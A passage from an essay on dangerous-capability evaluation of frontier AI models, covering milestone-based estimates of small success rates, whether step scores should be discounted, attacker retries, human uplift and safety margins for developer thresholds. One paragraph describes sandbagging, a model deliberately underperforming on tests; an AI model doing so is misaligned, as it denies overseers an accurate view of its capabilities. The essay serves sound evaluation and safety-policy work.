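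Victims usually cannot undo the harm from an attack. One of OpenAI's conditions for tracking a risk under its framework is that the harm is immediate or cannot feasibly be repaired. An attack can therefore be an error-tolerant task for the attacker even when the defender must stop every attempt.

### Estimating a small success rate

Testers who want to use these formulas need an estimate of p, and a rate of 1% or less is expensive to measure by running the whole task. Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a cheaper way in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024). They divide a task into milestones that an agent has to reach in order, and test each milestone from a state in which the earlier ones are already complete. The estimate for the whole task is the product

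P(task) = P(first) × P(second, given the first) × P(third, given the first two) × …

Unlike the simple product rule, this doesn't assume that the steps are independent, because testers measure each rate given success so far.

Suppose a task has two milestones and the agent reaches each one 5% of the time. Its success rate on the whole task is 0.25%, and a tester who runs the whole task 100 times has a 78% chance of seeing no successes. A tester who runs each milestone 100 times will almost certainly see some successes at both. If each milestone is half the work, this takes about as much work as 100 full runs, but the variance of the estimated success rate is about a tenth as large.

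The main weakness of the milestone method is that there may be other ways to do the task. Suppose an agent completes a break-in by the testers' planned route 1% of the time and by other routes another 4% of the time. The method would give an estimate of 1%, although the true rate is 5%.

Other researchers tested the method in 2024 on ten small computing tasks. They mostly used GPT-4o and ran each milestone and each whole task 100 times. When a run counted as a success only if the agent reached every milestone in order, the estimates generally agreed with the measured success rates. When only the final answer counted, the estimates were usually too low, and for seven of the ten tasks the true rate fell outside the estimate's 97.5% confidence interval. The second comparison is the relevant one for thresholds, because a successful attack does harm whichever route the attacker took.

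The starting state can also distort the estimate. On one of the ten tasks, the agent reached the first milestone in only seven of 100 runs, and its solutions were poor. The estimated success rate for the whole task was 0.1% when the second milestone started from those solutions and 4.3% when it started from a solution written by a person. The measured rate was 1%.

If an agent never gets past a milestone, Phuong and colleagues have an expert help it. The model proposes several next actions, and the expert picks the first one on the list that would make progress. The further down the list that action is, the lower the estimated chance that the agent would have succeeded alone. Even the first action counts as only a 50% chance, so ten steps that the agent would always get right bring the estimate down to less than one in 1,000. On a task that the agent completed 30% of the time, this method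 gave an estimate of 5%.

When setting a threshold, underestimating a model's capability is usually more dangerous than overestimating it, because it delays safeguards. Milestone results can show that a model is closer to finishing a task than its completion rate of zero suggests. But testers can't safely conclude from them that a model is far from finishing unless they have good reason to think there is no other way to complete the task.

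### Why tolerant scores might deserve a discount

Some people would discount error-tolerant scores because most serious harms require completing a chain of steps. An unfinished weapon or a half-completed intrusion may do little damage. Two models can also have the same step score even though one sometimes completes an attack and the other never does.

Past tests support the discount. Models completed half the steps of AISI's simulated attack before any model finished it. In Active Site's trial, novices with AI were no better at finishing the core laboratory tasks than novices without it, although one of the models they used had outscored most virologists. If the half-finished attack or the virology score had triggered a threshold, it would have done so before anyone had shown that a model could finish the attack or help a novice finish the laboratory tasks.

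Anthropic also found that one of its early thresholds was too low. Its first policy required stronger safeguards for models that showed a certain level of ability to copy themselves and adapt without human help. In October 2024 the company turned that threshold into a checkpoint for further testing, because it no longer believed that this level of ability required those safeguards.

Unnecessary restrictions can also reduce safety. Defenders use the same models to find flaws before attackers do, so delaying a model that can't complete attacks may help only attackers who already have other tools. And if a company treats every new model as dangerous because it scores well on question-answering tests, its staff and the public learn very little when a model crosses a threshold.

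### Why a discount can be dangerous

A low completion rate offers less protection when many people try. Suppose each attempt has a 2% chance of success, half of all failures end an attacker's campaign, and attackers otherwise keep trying until they succeed. One attacker then has a 4% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 55% among 20 independent attackers and 98% among 100. Catching one attacker does not stop the others unless defenders learn from the attempt and protect every target.

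People can also do the steps that a model can't. Suppose a project has ten stages, and a model has a 95% chance of success on each of the first nine but only 5% on the last. It completes the project 3% of the time (0.95^9 × 0.05 ≈ 0.032). If a person takes over the last stage and succeeds 95% of the time, the completion rate rises to 60%. The model's average success rate across stages, 86%, is a better guide to its value to that person than its 3% completion rate. A completion test without human help measures the danger from an autonomous agent, which may be much smaller than the danger from a person and model working together.

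This objection is weaker where the missing skill is rare. If only a few hundred specialists can do the weak stage, most groups can't fill the gap. Anthropic defines its threshold for novel weapons by this kind of scarcity, so which stage is weakest matters as much as how many are weak.

Testers may also get less out of a model than its users eventually will. In an October 2024 entry in its public record of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as best-of-N, which means generating several answers and choosing the best. If a model succeeds 2% of the time and someone can recognise a success, choosing from ten attempts raises the rate to 18%. Anthropic thought the risk of substantial underestimation was low in that case. But users have months to find better methods, while testers may have only days or weeks.

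A model might also perform badly on purpose. OpenAI's framework calls this sandbagging and lists it as a research category. If OpenAI can't overcome sandbagging with better testing methods, the framework allows it to replace the model's measured score with a cautious upper estimate of what the model could do.

The strongest objection to a discount is that completion rates can rise quickly. Under the product rule, if errors are rare, the chance of finishing a task with n steps is close to e^(−xn), where x is the error rate per step and e is about 2.718. Halving x raises this chance to its square root, so a completion rate of 1% rises to 10% after one halving, 32% after two and 56% after three. If error rates halve as quickly as METR's time horizons double, the completion rate would go from 1% to 56% in less than a year. A discount that was justified when a model was tested could be badly wrong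 by the time the company has trained its next one.

I find no contradiction between the two sides' evidence.

Discounting a model's scores on error-tolerant tasks is reasonable when estimating what it can finish today, without help, against people who respond to failed attempts. The discounted estimate is a poor guide to when a company should start preparing safeguards, because preparation takes time and the model's completion rate may rise in the meantime.

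### What developers could report

A developer could make its threshold decisions easier to check by publishing several results for the same dangerous task. For the ten-stage project above, with attempts assumed to be independent, they would be:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Average success on single stages | 86% |
| Whole project, one attempt | 3% |
| Whole project, ten free attempts | 27% |
| Whole project, if half of failures end the campaign | 6% |
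| Whole project, with a skilled person on the weakest stage | 60% |

A company would need to publish both figures, because the first alone would exaggerate what the model can do by itself and the second alone would hide how useful it could be to a skilled team. The report would also need to state how many retries and how much computing power the model had, and whether a failure could end the run. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether 27% reflects a better model or just more attempts.

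Testing the weakest stage separately is often the easiest way to learn more. In the example, perfecting the nine strong stages would raise the completion rate only from 3% to 5%, while raising the weak stage's success rate from 5% to 50% would raise the completion rate to 32%. Testers should therefore repeat the weak stage many times, look for ways around it, and check how much training a person would need to do it instead of the AI. Publishing the details could help attackers, but Anthropic's policy allows the company to remove dangerous information from its public risk reports and, in some circumstances, requires it to show a fuller version to outside reviewers.

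### Setting a safety margin

A company also has to act early enough for safeguards to be ready. Anthropic's first policy included a sixfold buffer in training scale between a tested model and a dangerous one. The company dropped the fixed figure in October 2024 because it judged the science of evaluation too immature to determine how large the buffer should be. It switched to informal estimates of how further training and research would change evaluation results.

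The measured rate of progress offers another way to set the margin. Suppose safeguards must be ready before the completion rate reaches a limit L, the company needs t months to prepare them, and the error rate halves every T months. By the square-root rule, the company should start when the completion rate reaches

L^(2^(t/T))

The table shows the starting points for a limit of 10%. It uses METR's latest doubling time and AISI's two estimates for hacking tasks as the time in which error rates halve:

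| Time needed | Halving every 8 months | Every 4.7 months | Every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 5% | 3% | 1.7% |
| 6 months | 2% | 0.4% | 0.07% |
| 12 months | 0.15% | 1 in 740,000 | practically zero |

Six months is a realistic allowance, since Anthropic publishes its risk reports every three to six months. At the fastest pace, the company would have to start preparing when the model completed the task in about one of every 1,500 attempts. By the rule of three, showing that a model is still below that level would take about 4,500 runs without a success. Few companies could run a task that takes hours that many times, so most would have to rely on step scores and milestones for early warning.

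The calculation assumes that every step improves at the same rate. If one hard step blocks most runs, as may have happened on AISI's The Last Ones, the completion rate could jump when a new model can do that step. A fixed margin in benchmark points would not solve the problem either, because the same gain in points can change the completion rate by very different amounts.

*OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki wants these limits to use a broader measure, perplexity, as the shared metric. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Because perplexity averages over many tokens, it tolerates errors even more than partial credit does. It could help regulators track the pace of progress,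 but a limit based on it would still need tests of whole tasks, because two models with the same perplexity may differ greatly in what they can finish with tools and retries.

Anthropic has based one threshold decision on expected progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a company filing of 10 November 2026, in which Anthropic said it had met its threshold for automated AI research because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not what it had observed in current models. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, Anthropic said it did not think that model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are consistent because Anthropic's policy counts an expected doubling of progress as well as an observed one. Outsiders can check such a decision only if the company also publishes its forecast,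 including which results it expects to change and by when.
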